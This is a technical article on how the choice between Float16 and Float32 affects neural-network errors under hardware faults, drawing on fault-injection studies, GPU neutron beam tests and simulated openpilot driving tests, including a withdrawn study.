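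This seems to contradict the electromagnetic tests, in which damage to the early layers was the most harmful, but the faults were very different. One wrong value in an early layer leaves thousands of correct ones around it, while a pulse that corrupts much of a small early layer leaves later layers without usable input. Designers therefore can't apply a ranking of layers from one kind of fault to another.

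The team also replaced Float16 with 8-bit integers in Phi's compressing layers. On the science questions, accuracy under a fault rose from 81.8% to 83.0%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. The test injected a fault into every inference, whereas nearly every inference in a product would be fault-free, so the loss of accuracy would apply almost all the time and the gain only rarely. The replacement makes sense only if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ordinary mistakes it adds.

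### How one flip relabels a road scene

In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) injected 155,000 single-bit faults into a Float32 network with 31 million parameters. The network assigns each pixel in a camera image of a road scene to one of six classes, including road, lane markings, vegetation and sky. The team measured the share of pixels that changed class in ten test images.

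The last layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each class's score. All six biases were smaller than 1 in magnitude, while the layer's scores lay between about −7 and 12. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias makes it so large that the model predicts its class at every pixel, which changes every pixel of the other classes. Flipping that bit in a negative bias stops the model from ever predicting its class, so only that class's pixels change. The harm can therefore be calculated in advance from how common each class is.

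With each bias equally likely to be hit, the expected share of changed pixels is

(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) / 6 = 37.29%

The measured share was 34%. Most of the total comes from the three positive biases.

The study did not test Float16, but the same reasoning applies. The smallest positive bias, 0.0394, would become about 2,600 in Float16 and about 10^37 in Float32. Both are far larger than any competing score, so the class would win everywhere in either format, even though the error is smaller in Float16.

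The most sensitive parameters were the scale factors in the normalisation layers, which lay between 0.1 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit turned factors of 1 or more into infinity or NaN. Smaller factors became huge finite numbers, which then became infinite when divided by a small number. The network rarely recovered, except when a negative weight turned the infinity negative and ReLU replaced it with zero.

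Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also tested a version with 99% of the parameters removed. It was almost as accurate as the original but less robust to each bit flip. But it has a hundredth as many bits for a particle to hit, so its risk per hour of driving could still be lower.

### Is a finite error harder to notice?

Software can easily detect infinities and NaNs, but a wrong finite number is hard to tell from a correct one. Float16 faults produce moderate values more often than Float32 faults do, so more of them may go unnoticed. The best evidence on this comes from training rather than inference.

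*LLM-PRISM* covers 7,664 training runs of two small language models, and each run had one defective GPU. It took the error patterns from simulations of the GPU's circuits. A run counts as worse if it finished with a perplexity more than 1% away from the fault-free value. For the smaller model, the runs ended as follows:

| Format | Unaffected | Finished but worse | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
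| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Faults harmed fewer Float16 runs than bfloat16 runs, but 40% of the harmed Float16 runs finished without crashing and produced a worse model, compared with 19% for bfloat16. The expectation therefore holds in this experiment. The paper ranks bfloat16 above Float16 because the final quality of bfloat16 models varied less, but that comparison leaves out the runs that crashed, and bfloat16 had many more of them.

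The paper attributes the extra crashes to the lower-precision formats' narrower range. This can't be right for bfloat16, which has a far wider range than Float16. More plausibly, exponent faults in bfloat16 create much larger numbers, which overflow in later steps.

Inference differs from training in ways that weaken the comparison. A defective GPU can disturb a training run thousands of times, and the training software checks for NaNs. A deployed network may have no such check, so even a NaN can go unnoticed. Under the IEEE 754 rules, NaN is neither greater nor less than any number. A detector that keeps boxes scoring above 0.30 would therefore drop a box with a NaN score, while one that discards boxes scoring below 0.30 would keep it, and neither would report an error.

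bfloat16 can fail quietly too. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, a language model, with one flipped bit in the bfloat16 data that the model stores about the text so far. For every bit position except the top exponent bit, the new answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of at least 0.93 out of 1. They were different answers, but nothing in them would alert a reader.

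So a check for infinities and NaNs is useful in either format, but it will probably catch a smaller share of the harmful faults in Float16. A team that measured how well such a check works on a bfloat16 network should measure it again after switching to Float16.

### Deliberate flips in GPU memory

Random faults rarely hit the top exponent bit, but an attacker may be able to target it. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports bit flips deliberately induced in the memory of a physical NVIDIA A6000 GPU with error correction switched off. The flips hit the Float16 weights of five ImageNet classifiers. In the worst of 50 attempts per network, one flip in a top exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%. Flips in fraction bits changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

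The same attack did little to Float32 networks because none of the flips the team could produce happened to land on a Float32 top exponent bit. The team expects that a longer search would find one, so the result is not evidence that Float32 is safer. Error correction does not rule out such attacks, since *GPUThor* (2026) extends them to GPUs that have it switched on.

Integer weights are also vulnerable. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one carefully chosen bit flip brought language models close to zero accuracy in both bfloat16 and 8-bit integer form. Random flips can occasionally have a similar effect. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small language model with 8-bit integer weights in 500 runs, with random faults at a bit error rate of 3 × 10^−4. Perplexity stayed near normal in most runs, but it rose above 100 in 26 runs and reached 6,442 in the worst. An average over all 500 runs would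 largely hide the severity of these failures.

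## What neutron beam tests on graphics processors have found

In a fault injection study, researchers choose which bits or values to corrupt, and the results depend on that choice. In a beam test, neutrons hit every part of the chip, including schedulers and control circuits that injection software cannot reach. A beam test can therefore measure how often a network fails, while injection measures only what happens after a fault occurs. The two methods at first seemed to disagree about Float16.

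### How a beam test works

Most published tests on GPUs took place at ChipIR in England or at Los Alamos in the United States. The GPU repeatedly runs a network on the same inputs, and the test software compares each output with a fault-free one. A watchdog restarts the program if it hangs, and a remote switch turns the power off and on if the whole computer hangs.

At ChipIR, about 3.5 million neutrons cross each square centimetre every second, nearly a billion times the natural rate at sea level. One minute in the beam equals about 1,800 years of natural exposure. Neutrons from a beam this strong could cause several faults in the same run, which would almost never happen in service, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs.

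The conversion to a FIT rate is:

FIT = (errors / neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10^9

The 13 is the natural hourly neutron flux at sea level. The part in brackets is the cross-section, which has units of area and can be thought of as the size of the target a neutron must hit to cause an error.

In *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*, Gupta, Lo and Callegari (2024) explain that NVIDIA's engineers use the same formula. The engineers test purpose-built chips because the beam makes other components fail when a full PC is in its path. Their slides show why absolute FIT rates are approximate. Counting neutrons of all energies gives 1.84 times as many as counting only those above 10 MeV. When the engineers weakened the beam tenfold, they got much higher FIT rates than expected. Comparing two formats in the same beam avoids most of these problems.

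### Why Float16 can fail less often

*Impact of Reduced Precision in the Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes tests of 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit versions of YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. When the team injected faults into the GPU's registers, a fault was more likely to affect detection at lower precision. But when they ran the network on NVIDIA V100 GPUs in a neutron beam, 16-bit precision reduced the error rate by up to half.

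Both results can be true because errors per hour equal faults per hour times the probability that a fault causes an error, as in the earlier comparison of stored weights. If a Float16 program has 60% fewer faults per hour than its Float32 version, but each fault is 25% more likely to cause an error, its error rate is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 times the Float32 rate.

Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, looked for the cause of the lower fault rate. They ran small programs that only add, multiply, or multiply and add, and measured each program's FIT rate in the beam. On Volta GPUs, the V100's generation, the rate rose with precision. Higher-precision arithmetic uses more circuitry, so neutrons have more to hit. An ordinary Volta core also computes Float16 results in pairs, so each result occupies about half as much hardware.

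A program that spends twice as long in the beam is hit by twice as many neutrons and has twice as many errors, so its FIT rate stays the same. Speed alone therefore does not explain the beam result. The rate rises when a program uses more of the chip at once.

The 2021 study also concluded, from comparing 64-bit with 32-bit programs, that the harm per fault hardly depends on precision. This seems to contradict the earlier register injections. The study does not establish whether a fault does more harm in Float16, which was left out of the comparison because the injection tool could not yet corrupt Float16 instructions.

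### One fault, many wrong numbers

In their 2022 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues addressed that question by testing YOLOv3 on a V100 with both methods. In the beam, the Float16 version had a lower rate of silent data corruption than the Float32 version. Critical errors made up 21% of the silent corruptions in Float16 and 27% in Float32, which the team considers similar.

For the injections, they used four kinds of fault, three of which corrupt more than a single bit. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together. A fault in the circuits that schedule a warp can spoil the results of all 32. The team therefore injected:

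- one flipped bit in the result of one instruction
- a random value in place of one result
- random values in place of one result in every thread of a warp
- zeros in place of one result in every thread of a warp

They injected 2,000 faults of each kind into each version of YOLOv3. The approximate figures in this table follow from ratios that the study reports:

| Source of faults | Output changed, Float16 | Output changed, Float32 | Critical share of changed outputs, Float16 | Critical share of changed outputs, Float32 |
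|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | 9.3% | 2.9% | about 7% | about 3% |
| All four kinds combined | 27.6% | 25.7% | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | unknown | unknown | 21% | 27% |

The beam row has two unknowns because nobody can count the faults that had no effect.

A single bit flip was 3.2 times as likely to change the output in Float16 as in Float32. This is partly because a 32-bit register holds two Float16 values but only one Float32 value, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit a top exponent bit.

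With all four kinds of fault combined, the difference between the formats almost disappears, because random values do great damage in either format and account for most of the total. If Float32 has twice as many faults per hour, the single-flip results predict that Float16 will still have 1.6 times as many errors as Float32. The combined results predict about half as many, which is much closer to what the 2019 beam test found.

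Single flips also understated how serious the errors were. With the combined faults, the share of errors that were critical was 3.53 times as high in Float16 and 8.66 times as high in Float32. The Float32 factor is very uncertain because only about 58 of the 2,000 single flips (2.9%) changed the output, and about two of those changes were critical. The team also injected faults only on images that had produced critical errors in the beam, so the injected shares may be higher than they would be on ordinary images. The team used equal numbers of each kind of fault for convenience, since nobody knows the proportions in which real hardware produces them.

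Replacing a register's contents with a random value is worse for Float16 in one respect, because it corrupts both of the results stored there. Earlier beam tests had found errors in both results, so the team replaced the whole register instead of half of it. A fault that affects a whole warp can corrupt 64 Float16 results, compared with 32 Float32 results.

These results are often next to each other in a matrix. Matrix multiplication accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks the team tested. The team classified its errors by whether they affected a single value, part of a row or column, a rectangular block, or scattered values. Blocks are potentially the most harmful because later layers receive a whole region of wrong values, and a test that flips one bit in one number never produces them. When the team injected faults across a warp in ordinary matrix multiplication, 99%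 of the resulting errors were blocks in Float16 and 95% in Float32.

Better fault models still cannot replace beam tests. In the 2021 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues combined injection results with the measured FIT rates of individual circuits to predict the error rates of 15 programs. Most predictions of silent corruption were within a factor of 5, which is useful for planning but too coarse to compare Float16 with Float32, since they differ by only about a factor of 2. Crash predictions were far worse. With ECC on, the V100's actual crash rate was on average 46,700 times the predicted rate, because most crashes began in circuits that the injection tools could not reach.

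### What ECC misses

Because ECC checks only stored data, many faults in the processor core get past it. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model*, measured its effect on the K40, an older NVIDIA GPU. With ECC on, three networks had only 14% to 22% as many silent corruptions as with it off. (The later journal version words these figures as reductions of 14% to 22%, which does not fit its other results.)

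The errors that remained with ECC were much more likely to be critical. In YOLOv1, an early version of the detector, the critical share rose from 8% to 61%. An exposure that caused 100 silent corruptions without ECC, 8 of them critical, would cause 21 with ECC, about 13 of them critical. The increase from 8 to 13 may be chance, but there is no sign of a decrease. In Faster R-CNN, another detector, the same calculation gives a fall from 5 critical errors to about 3.

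The likely explanation is that the memory faults ECC corrects tend to affect single values or lines, which a network can often tolerate, while the remaining faults more often corrupt blocks of values. Crashes rose by up to 30% in these networks with ECC on, because ECC stops the program when it detects an error it cannot correct.

A buyer can therefore infer little from "protected by ECC" about critical errors that start in the processor core. Running the calculation twice and comparing the results can catch some of them. Basso, Hübner and colleagues found that a second copy in lower precision adds less overhead and detects most errors, but not all.

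### What tensor cores change

Tensor cores are NVIDIA's units for matrix multiplication. On Volta, they multiply 4 × 4 Float16 matrices in a single operation. They also accept Float32 inputs, but the GPU first converts these to Float16, so a beam test labelled "Float32 with tensor cores" does not test full Float32 multiplication.

The 2022 study compared large matrix multiplications with and without tensor cores. Without tensor cores, the rate of silent corruption was about twice as high in Float32 as in Float16. Tensor cores lowered the rate slightly in Float16 but raised it by an average of 20% in Float32, probably because the conversions used more of the chip.

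Tensor cores are larger than ordinary arithmetic units, so neutrons are more likely to hit them. In the 2021 tests, programs that used only tensor cores had 9 to 12 times the FIT rate of programs that used ordinary multiply-and-add units. But one tensor-core instruction replaces many ordinary ones, along with the fetching and scheduling they need, so a complete matrix multiplication can still have fewer silent errors.

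Tensor cores also produced more errors in single values, which are usually less harmful than errors in blocks of values. When the team injected faults across a warp, the share of block errors fell with tensor cores from 99% to 95% in Float16 and from 95% to 69% in Float32. The team thinks rounding may hide some faults, because Volta's tensor cores round towards zero instead of to the nearest value.

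The disadvantage of tensor cores is that programs crash more often in both formats. Tensor cores require threads to coordinate closely, and a fault in the circuits that synchronise the threads tends to stop the program. A car that can restart its detector quickly may still be better off using tensor cores, but one that needs uninterrupted output may not.

### Critical errors per hour in each format

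The teams published the V100 results only as relative rates to protect their industrial partners' data, so calculating hourly rates requires an assumed starting point, here a silent corruption rate of 10 FIT for the Float32 network. The table applies the critical shares measured in the beam tests to two cases for Float16, one with half as many silent corruptions as Float32 and one with the same number. The last column is for a million cars, each driven two hours a day.

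| Format | Silent corruptions | Critical share | Critical errors per hour | Critical errors per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float32 | 10 FIT | 27% | 2.7 × 10^−9 | 2.0 |
| Float16, half the corruption rate | 5 FIT | 21% | 1.05 × 10^−9 | 0.8 |
| Float16, same corruption rate | 10 FIT | 21% | 2.1 × 10^−9 | 1.5 |

With these shares, Float16 would have more critical errors than Float32 only if its silent corruption rate were at least 29% higher. If the critical shares are in fact equal, the format with the higher silent corruption rate would have more critical errors.

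These rates assume that the network runs continuously. A driving network usually has a fixed frame rate, so a faster version spends more time idle. If the network runs for 40 of every 50 milliseconds in Float32 and 20 in Float16, neutrons have half as much time to disturb a Float16 calculation, and its errors per driving hour fall by a further half. This advantage disappears if developers use the spare time to run a larger network.

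The table leaves out faults in main memory, where the weights are stored, because the beam tests counted only errors from the processor core. All the V100 tests of YOLOv3 in the 2022 study had ECC switched on, so they do not show how the formats would compare on an unprotected chip. The K40 and V100 are also old, and both are data-centre GPUs. A team would need to test the factor of 2 on a current automotive processor before relying on it.

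### When lower precision does not help

Lower precision does not improve reliability on every kind of chip. *Reliability evaluation of mixed-precision architectures* (Fernandes Dos Santos, Lunardi and colleagues, 2019) compared NVIDIA GPUs with Intel's Xeon Phi processors and with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. On GPUs, half-precision programs generally completed more runs before a failure. On the Xeon Phi, 32-bit programs had higher error rates than 64-bit ones, because the compiler translated the two versions into very different machine instructions.

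On FPGAs, lower precision needs a smaller circuit and usually fails less often. But Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, show how misleading the total error rate can be. They built three versions of a small digit classifier, all with 95% accuracy, and tested them in the Los Alamos beam. The Float16 version used about 40% less circuitry than the Float32 version and had 22% fewer output errors, but a much larger share of those errors changed the answer:

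| Format | Output errors, with Float32 set to 100 | Critical share | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float32 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| Float16 | 78 | about 18% | 14 |
| 8-bit integer | 28 | about 15% | 4 |

Switching to Float16 reduced the number of errors but doubled the number of wrong classifications. Libano and colleagues point out that the sign and exponent make up 28% of the bits in Float32 and 37.5% in Float16. This can explain only part of the change, since the share of errors that caused wrong classifications rose about 2.5 times. Many Float32 errors were also tiny. Ignoring differences of up to 1% removed 43% of the tolerable errors in Float32, while the error rate in Float16 fell by only 8%. This helps to explain why a smaller share of Float32 errors caused wrong classifications, but not why Float16 produced more wrong classifications in total.

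Faults also work differently on an FPGA than on a GPU. An FPGA stores its circuit layout in memory, and a bit flip there can rewire the circuit until someone reloads the layout. When Libano and colleagues saw an error, they reran the same image, and the error always came back. The same fault could therefore affect every frame, as a wrong weight can.

Speed mattered even more in their other experiment, which compared a small, slow circuit with a large, parallel one. The large one was 133 times as likely to have an error at any moment, but it was more than 1,000 times as fast, so it completed over seven times as many runs between failures. For a camera with a fixed frame rate, the large circuit would have fewer errors per hour only if faults during its idle time did no harm. Since these faults persisted, the system would have to clear them by reloading the circuit's layout before each frame.

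Compiler choices can change the result on the same chip. The 2021 GPU study used two fault-injection tools that needed different compiler versions. On the K40, the chance that a fault affected the program was on average 18% higher with the newer tool and compiler, and in one program the two results differed by a factor of 2.6. The tools themselves also differed, but the team suspects that better compiler optimisation contributed, because removing unnecessary instructions leaves fewer places where a fault has no effect.

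*Impact of Optimizations on the Reliability of DNNs on GPUs and FPGAs*, a 2026 conference talk by Fernandes Dos Santos, reported that compiler settings, precision and circuit reuse can each change both the failure rate and the severity of failures. A faster version may produce more correct results over time even if its failure rate is higher. The number of correct results over time is a good measure for a data centre, where the goal is to produce as many as possible, but in a car, extra correct frames do not necessarily make up for a missed pedestrian.

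### Newer processors and vision transformers

More recent beam tests use vision transformers, but they mostly compare networks and inputs rather than Float16 and Float32. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) describe tests of two of these, ViT and Swin, on NVIDIA RTX A2000 GPUs with ECC on. Testing each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set for one hour would take 5.7 years of beam time, so they studied how much the choice of images affects the results.

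They measured confidence as the gap between the network's top two probabilities, and tested the 32 most confident correct answers, the 32 least confident ones, and random batches. The published cross-sections convert to these rates:

| Images | Critical errors |
|---|---|
| Random, or high confidence | 0.7 to 2.4 FIT |
| Low confidence | 10.7 FIT on average |

For one of the low-confidence images, ViT scored "ambulance" only slightly above "old car" and "fire truck". Such close scores also make a network sensitive to rounding. A safety test based on random images could therefore miss much of the risk from faults or conversion to lower precision in difficult scenes.

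The exact ratios are less certain because, at the average beam exposure, these rates correspond to about 27 critical errors for a low-confidence set and only two to six for each of the others. Software simulations on the full validation set support the pattern more strongly. In these simulations, injected faults changed about half of the least confident answers, compared with 0.6% of Swin's and 1.5% of ViT's at the confidence levels where each network was most robust.

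*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and includes more than 70 hours of beam testing. A correction that limits extreme values fixed 90.7% of critical failures, which suggests that most of them involved numbers far outside the normal range.

*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six vision transformers on a small Google accelerator that uses only 8-bit integers. The larger of two standard designs had twice as many attention heads as the smaller and five times its FIT rate. The transformer layers had the highest error rate, but errors in the first stage, which cuts the image into patches and encodes them, were more likely to change the answer. Protecting only the transformer layers would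 therefore leave out the stage where an error is most likely to affect the result.

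## What the openpilot tests show across versions and precisions

Fault injection and beam tests mostly measure how often outputs are wrong, but in a car, a wrong output matters only if it changes how the car moves. Measuring that requires a closed-loop test, in which the network steers a simulated car and the car's new position determines the network's next input. Two research teams have run such tests on openpilot with bit flips in the network's weights. The second team, which has since withdrawn its paper, also tested a newer release with Float16 weights. Even if all its numbers were correct, they could not isolate the effect of using Float16 instead of Float32.

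### Why researchers study openpilot

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It steers, accelerates and brakes in more than 250 car models, while the driver supervises and must be ready to take over. comma.ai's release announcement *openpilot 0.10* refers to a fleet of 20,000 users in July 2025. Anyone can download the software and its driving network, change a weight and connect the result to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Few systems on public roads allow this.

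The Supercombo network handles most of openpilot's processing. Its convolutional layers process the camera images, and the network then adds other information, such as whether traffic keeps left or right, whether the driver wants to change lanes, and a memory of earlier frames. Separate branches output the planned path, lane lines, road edges and vehicles ahead. Every layer is used for every frame, so a wrong weight is always in use.

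### Two flipped bits in one Float32 weight

Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits in a single Float32 weight, saved the damaged network and used it to drive a whole simulated trip. They chose double flips, which ECC detects but cannot correct. Because ECC normally stops the program when it detects such an error, the results apply mainly to computers without ECC, or to software that continues after the warning.

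Every drive used the same curved road in cloudy weather, with the same starting point and random seed. The team tested 1,000 randomly chosen fault sites, then the 500 and the 50 weights it ranked as most important. The importance score comes from research on pruning:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how much the network's error changes when the weight changes slightly, so the score estimates the effect of removing the weight. The score is only a rough guide to fault sensitivity, because a bit flip can also make the weight enormous, so a weight with a low score may still be dangerous.

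The team counted a forward hazard when the car followed the vehicle ahead too closely while moving faster than it. They counted a lane hazard when the car was travelling above a set speed and left its lane by more than a set distance, such as 0.1 metres.

| Weights with flipped bits | Forward hazard | Lane hazard | Collision | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
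| Random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| 500 most important | 3.3% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| 50 most important | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Some drives had both kinds of hazard. At least one hazard occurred in 2.6% of drives with random faults, compared with 22.7% of drives with faults in the top 50 weights. Selecting weights by importance score therefore found more harmful sites than random selection did, even though the score was designed for another purpose.

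Collisions were rare because openpilot often returned control to the driver first. The most common alert came from its planner, which used model predictive control (MPC), a method that repeatedly calculates a feasible course for the next few seconds. If the network's output left no feasible course, the planner alerted the driver. This happened in 19.8% of drives with random faults but only 4.0% of those with faults in the top 50 weights. This is probably because many random faults produced an impossible plan, while faults in important weights more often produced a wrong plan that the car could follow, which a feasibility check cannot detect.

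The low collision rates also depend on a driver who takes over in time. The same study tested Learning by Cheating, a fully autonomous research system with no driver alerts. Random faults caused a hazard in 5.9% of its drives, and each hazard ended in an accident.

In ordinary use, drivers have to take over for many other reasons. For openpilot 0.8.13, comma.ai counted one immediate system shutdown per 112 hours of assisted driving, mostly because of software faults and communication errors.

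The openpilot system returned control in 21.4% of the drives with random faults and in none without faults. That rate is hard to explain, because only about 6% of double flips in a Float32 weight include the top exponent bit. Either the system is unusually sensitive to small changes in its weights, or something else in the test setup contributed. A team should find out which bits caused those alerts before using the random-fault rate in a safety calculation.

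The rates for the top 50 weights are also less certain than they look. A collision rate of 0.5% cannot come from 50 drives, so the team must have tested each weight in many drives. Repeating the drives reduces the effect of chance in the simulator, but the result still depends on only 50 weights.

### The withdrawn study of openpilot 0.8.9

On April 4, 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented STAFI, a method for finding the bits that are most harmful when flipped, in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)*. They withdrew the paper 16 days later, saying that inconsistencies in how they had injected faults and analysed timing "may lead to incorrect conclusions". Its numbers are therefore unsuitable as evidence in a safety argument. The design is still worth examining because any team comparing two releases of a driving system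 will face the same problems.

The main experiments used openpilot 0.8.9, with Float32 weights. The simulated car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. In the four scenarios, it followed a curve, slowed to 20 miles per hour at an intersection, stopped for an obstacle, or had another vehicle cut in. The team looked for faults that would cause unwanted acceleration, steering to the left, steering to the right, or acceleration combined with steering to either side. They ran 20 drives for each combination of scenario and fault type, 400 in total.

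STAFI starts with the 100 weights that score highest on the importance formula above. It tries flipping their bits, keeps the flip that most distorts the planned path in the chosen direction, and repeats this for a second bit. It uses a separate set of rules to choose a dangerous moment to introduce the fault.

| Flipped bits | Moment of fault | Forward hazard | Lane hazard | Forward collision | Other collision |
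|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| STAFI's search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| STAFI's search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

On these figures, the choice of bits mattered much more than the timing of the fault. Steering faults acted fastest. Those that pulled the car to the right caused a lane hazard in every drive, after 1.3 seconds on average, leaving a driver very little time to react.

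The comparison with simpler methods is unfair, however. According to the paper, the simpler methods all flipped sign bits, while STAFI mostly chose exponent and sign bits. STAFI's advantage therefore comes partly from being allowed to flip exponent bits, which are far more dangerous, and the table cannot show how much comes from finding better weights. The 2024 study supports this explanation. When Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits in one of the top 50 weights, 7.9% of drives had a forward hazard and 16.3% had a lane hazard. In the 2026 study, a method with the same name that injected the fault at a random moment produced rates of 0% and 1%, the same as driving with no fault.

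According to the abstract, STAFI also found 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative. That number appears to be a ratio of summed hazard rates rather than of distinct faults. STAFI's two rates add up to 118.25%, which is 29.56 times the 4% total for the top 20 weights. That 4% includes a 1% lane hazard rate that also occurred without faults. The two methods also differed in how they chose when to introduce faults.

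Collisions were far more common in the STAFI tests than in the 2024 tests, where they never exceeded 0.5%. This may be partly because Schmedding and colleagues drove with the fault from the start, which gave openpilot's checks time to respond, whereas STAFI introduced it mid-drive. STAFI also searched for bit flips that would push the car in a particular direction, which may be more likely to produce a plan that the planner accepts. Zhao and colleagues report that faults could delay or suppress openpilot's warnings.

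### The test on openpilot 0.10.3

To test whether the search would work on a newer system, the team ran it on openpilot 0.10.3, which they describe as having a redesigned architecture and Float16 weights. They used only acceleration faults and two scenarios, the curve and the intersection, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The 40 drives with STAFI's bit flips had 14 forward hazards (35%), 20 lane hazards (50%) and 11 forward collisions (27.5%). Fault-free drives had no hazards.

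The 35% is not directly comparable with the 42.25% from the old release, which averages all five fault types, including steering faults. The closest match is the old release's result for acceleration faults alone, which comes from 80 drives. But those drives covered four scenarios, and the newer test left out two in which acceleration could easily cause a collision: a full stop and a vehicle cutting in.

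The published results do not separate the old release's drives by scenario, but simple counting sets limits. Acceleration faults caused 48 forward hazards in 80 drives. At most 40 of them could have occurred in the two omitted scenarios, so at least 8 occurred in the 40 drives on the curve and at the intersection. The old release's rate in those two scenarios was therefore somewhere between 20% and 100%. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

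| Outcome of acceleration faults | 0.8.9, all four scenarios | 0.8.9, possible range in the two shared scenarios | 0.10.3, same two scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward hazard | 60% | 20–100% | 35% |
| Lane hazard | 32.5% | 0–65% | 50% |
| Forward collision | 43.75% | 0–87.5% | 27.5% |

Every result for the new release falls within the possible range for the old one, so these figures can't show whether the new release did better or worse in the same situations, even if we ignore the number format.

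The sample is also small: for 14 hazards in 40 drives, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 51%. That interval covers only the simulator's randomness, which the 20 repeats were meant to average out. The tests may have used as few as one pair of flipped bits per scenario. A different pair could have a very different hazard rate, which repeating the same drive would not show. The 20 lane hazards could even have occurred in all 20 drives on the curve and none at the intersection, making the rates 100% and 0% rather than 50% in each scenario.

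A standard formula for repeated measurements shows how much this can matter. If each fault site has m drives, the number of independent drives that would give the same precision is

total drives / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between drives with the same fault. It ranges from 0, if the site makes no difference to the outcome, to 1, if the site fully determines it. If ρ is 0.5 and two sites have 20 drives each, the 40 drives give about as much information as four independent ones.

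The search probably changed as well. For Float32, the team searched only the upper 16 bits of each weight. A Float16 weight has only 16 bits, so that limit cannot apply directly, and the description of the newer test does not include a replacement.

### What comma.ai changed between the releases

comma.ai's own announcement, *openpilot 0.10.3*, describes "two minor changes" to the driving model. One replaced a layer that handles a fixed length of past information with one that can handle varying lengths. The other changed the noise added during training in a simulator. The announcement does not mention the number format, so the statement that the weights are in Float16 comes from Zhao and colleagues alone.

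Comma.ai's "minor changes" and the researchers' "redesigned architecture" can both be right, because comma.ai was comparing 0.10.3 with the previous release, while the researchers were comparing it with 0.8.9. The many changes between 0.8.9 and 0.10.3 include a second video stream with a wider view and, later, in *openpilot 0.10*, what comma.ai calls an entirely new training architecture. In this architecture, the network learns from a "world model", another network that predicts how a driving scene will develop.

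The safety check also changed, because by version 0.10 comma.ai had removed the MPC planner from steering, and from speed control in openpilot's Experimental mode. Failures of that planner caused most of the driver alerts in the 2024 random-fault tests, so a newer release could respond differently to the same wrong output from its network. In the standard mode, called Chill, a conventional rule for following other vehicles still controls speed, using the network's detection of the car ahead. The effect of an acceleration fault may therefore depend on the mode, and a test report has to specify which one was on.

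It is also unclear whether the newer network calculated in Float16 or Float32 during the simulation, because Zhao and colleagues mention Float16 only for the stored weights. If the software converted those weights to Float32 before calculating, as Google's software does on a CPU, the test covered Float16 storage but not Float16 arithmetic.

A desktop simulation may also fail to match the device in the car. When comma.ai deployed another of its networks, which watches the driver for signs of distraction, the number of alerts in real cars differed by 60% from what offline tests had predicted. The tests had run on ordinary PC processors, while the device ran the network in 8-bit form on a signal processor, and a bug in the training code had left some layers unprepared for the lower precision.

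### Why the format's effect cannot be separated

When two things change together, a difference in the result could come from either. Statisticians call this confounding. Here the network and the number format changed together, along with the planner and the scenarios. To see why more drives of the same kind would not help, suppose that the scenarios had matched and that the 60% and 35% forward hazard rates were exact. There are four combinations of network and format, and the study tested only two. Both of the following sets of invented numbers fit the measurements:

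| | Old network, Float32 | Old network, Float16 | New network, Float32 | New network, Float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 60% | not tested | not tested | 35% |
| If Float16 is weaker | 60% | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| If Float16 is safer | 60% | 45% | 50% | 35% |

In the second row, Float16 raises the hazard rate of either network by 15 percentage points, but the new network is so much more robust that the overall rate still falls. In the third row, Float16 lowers the rate by 15 points. Even a million drives with the two tested combinations would not show which row is correct.

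Even when the number format stays the same, the design of a network's output stage can raise the number of bit flips needed to disable it by a factor of at least 20. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes attacks on networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, all with weights stored as 8-bit integers. Between one and five chosen flips were enough to disable networks that output a movement directly, while networks that build up a movement in several steps took about 100 to 300.

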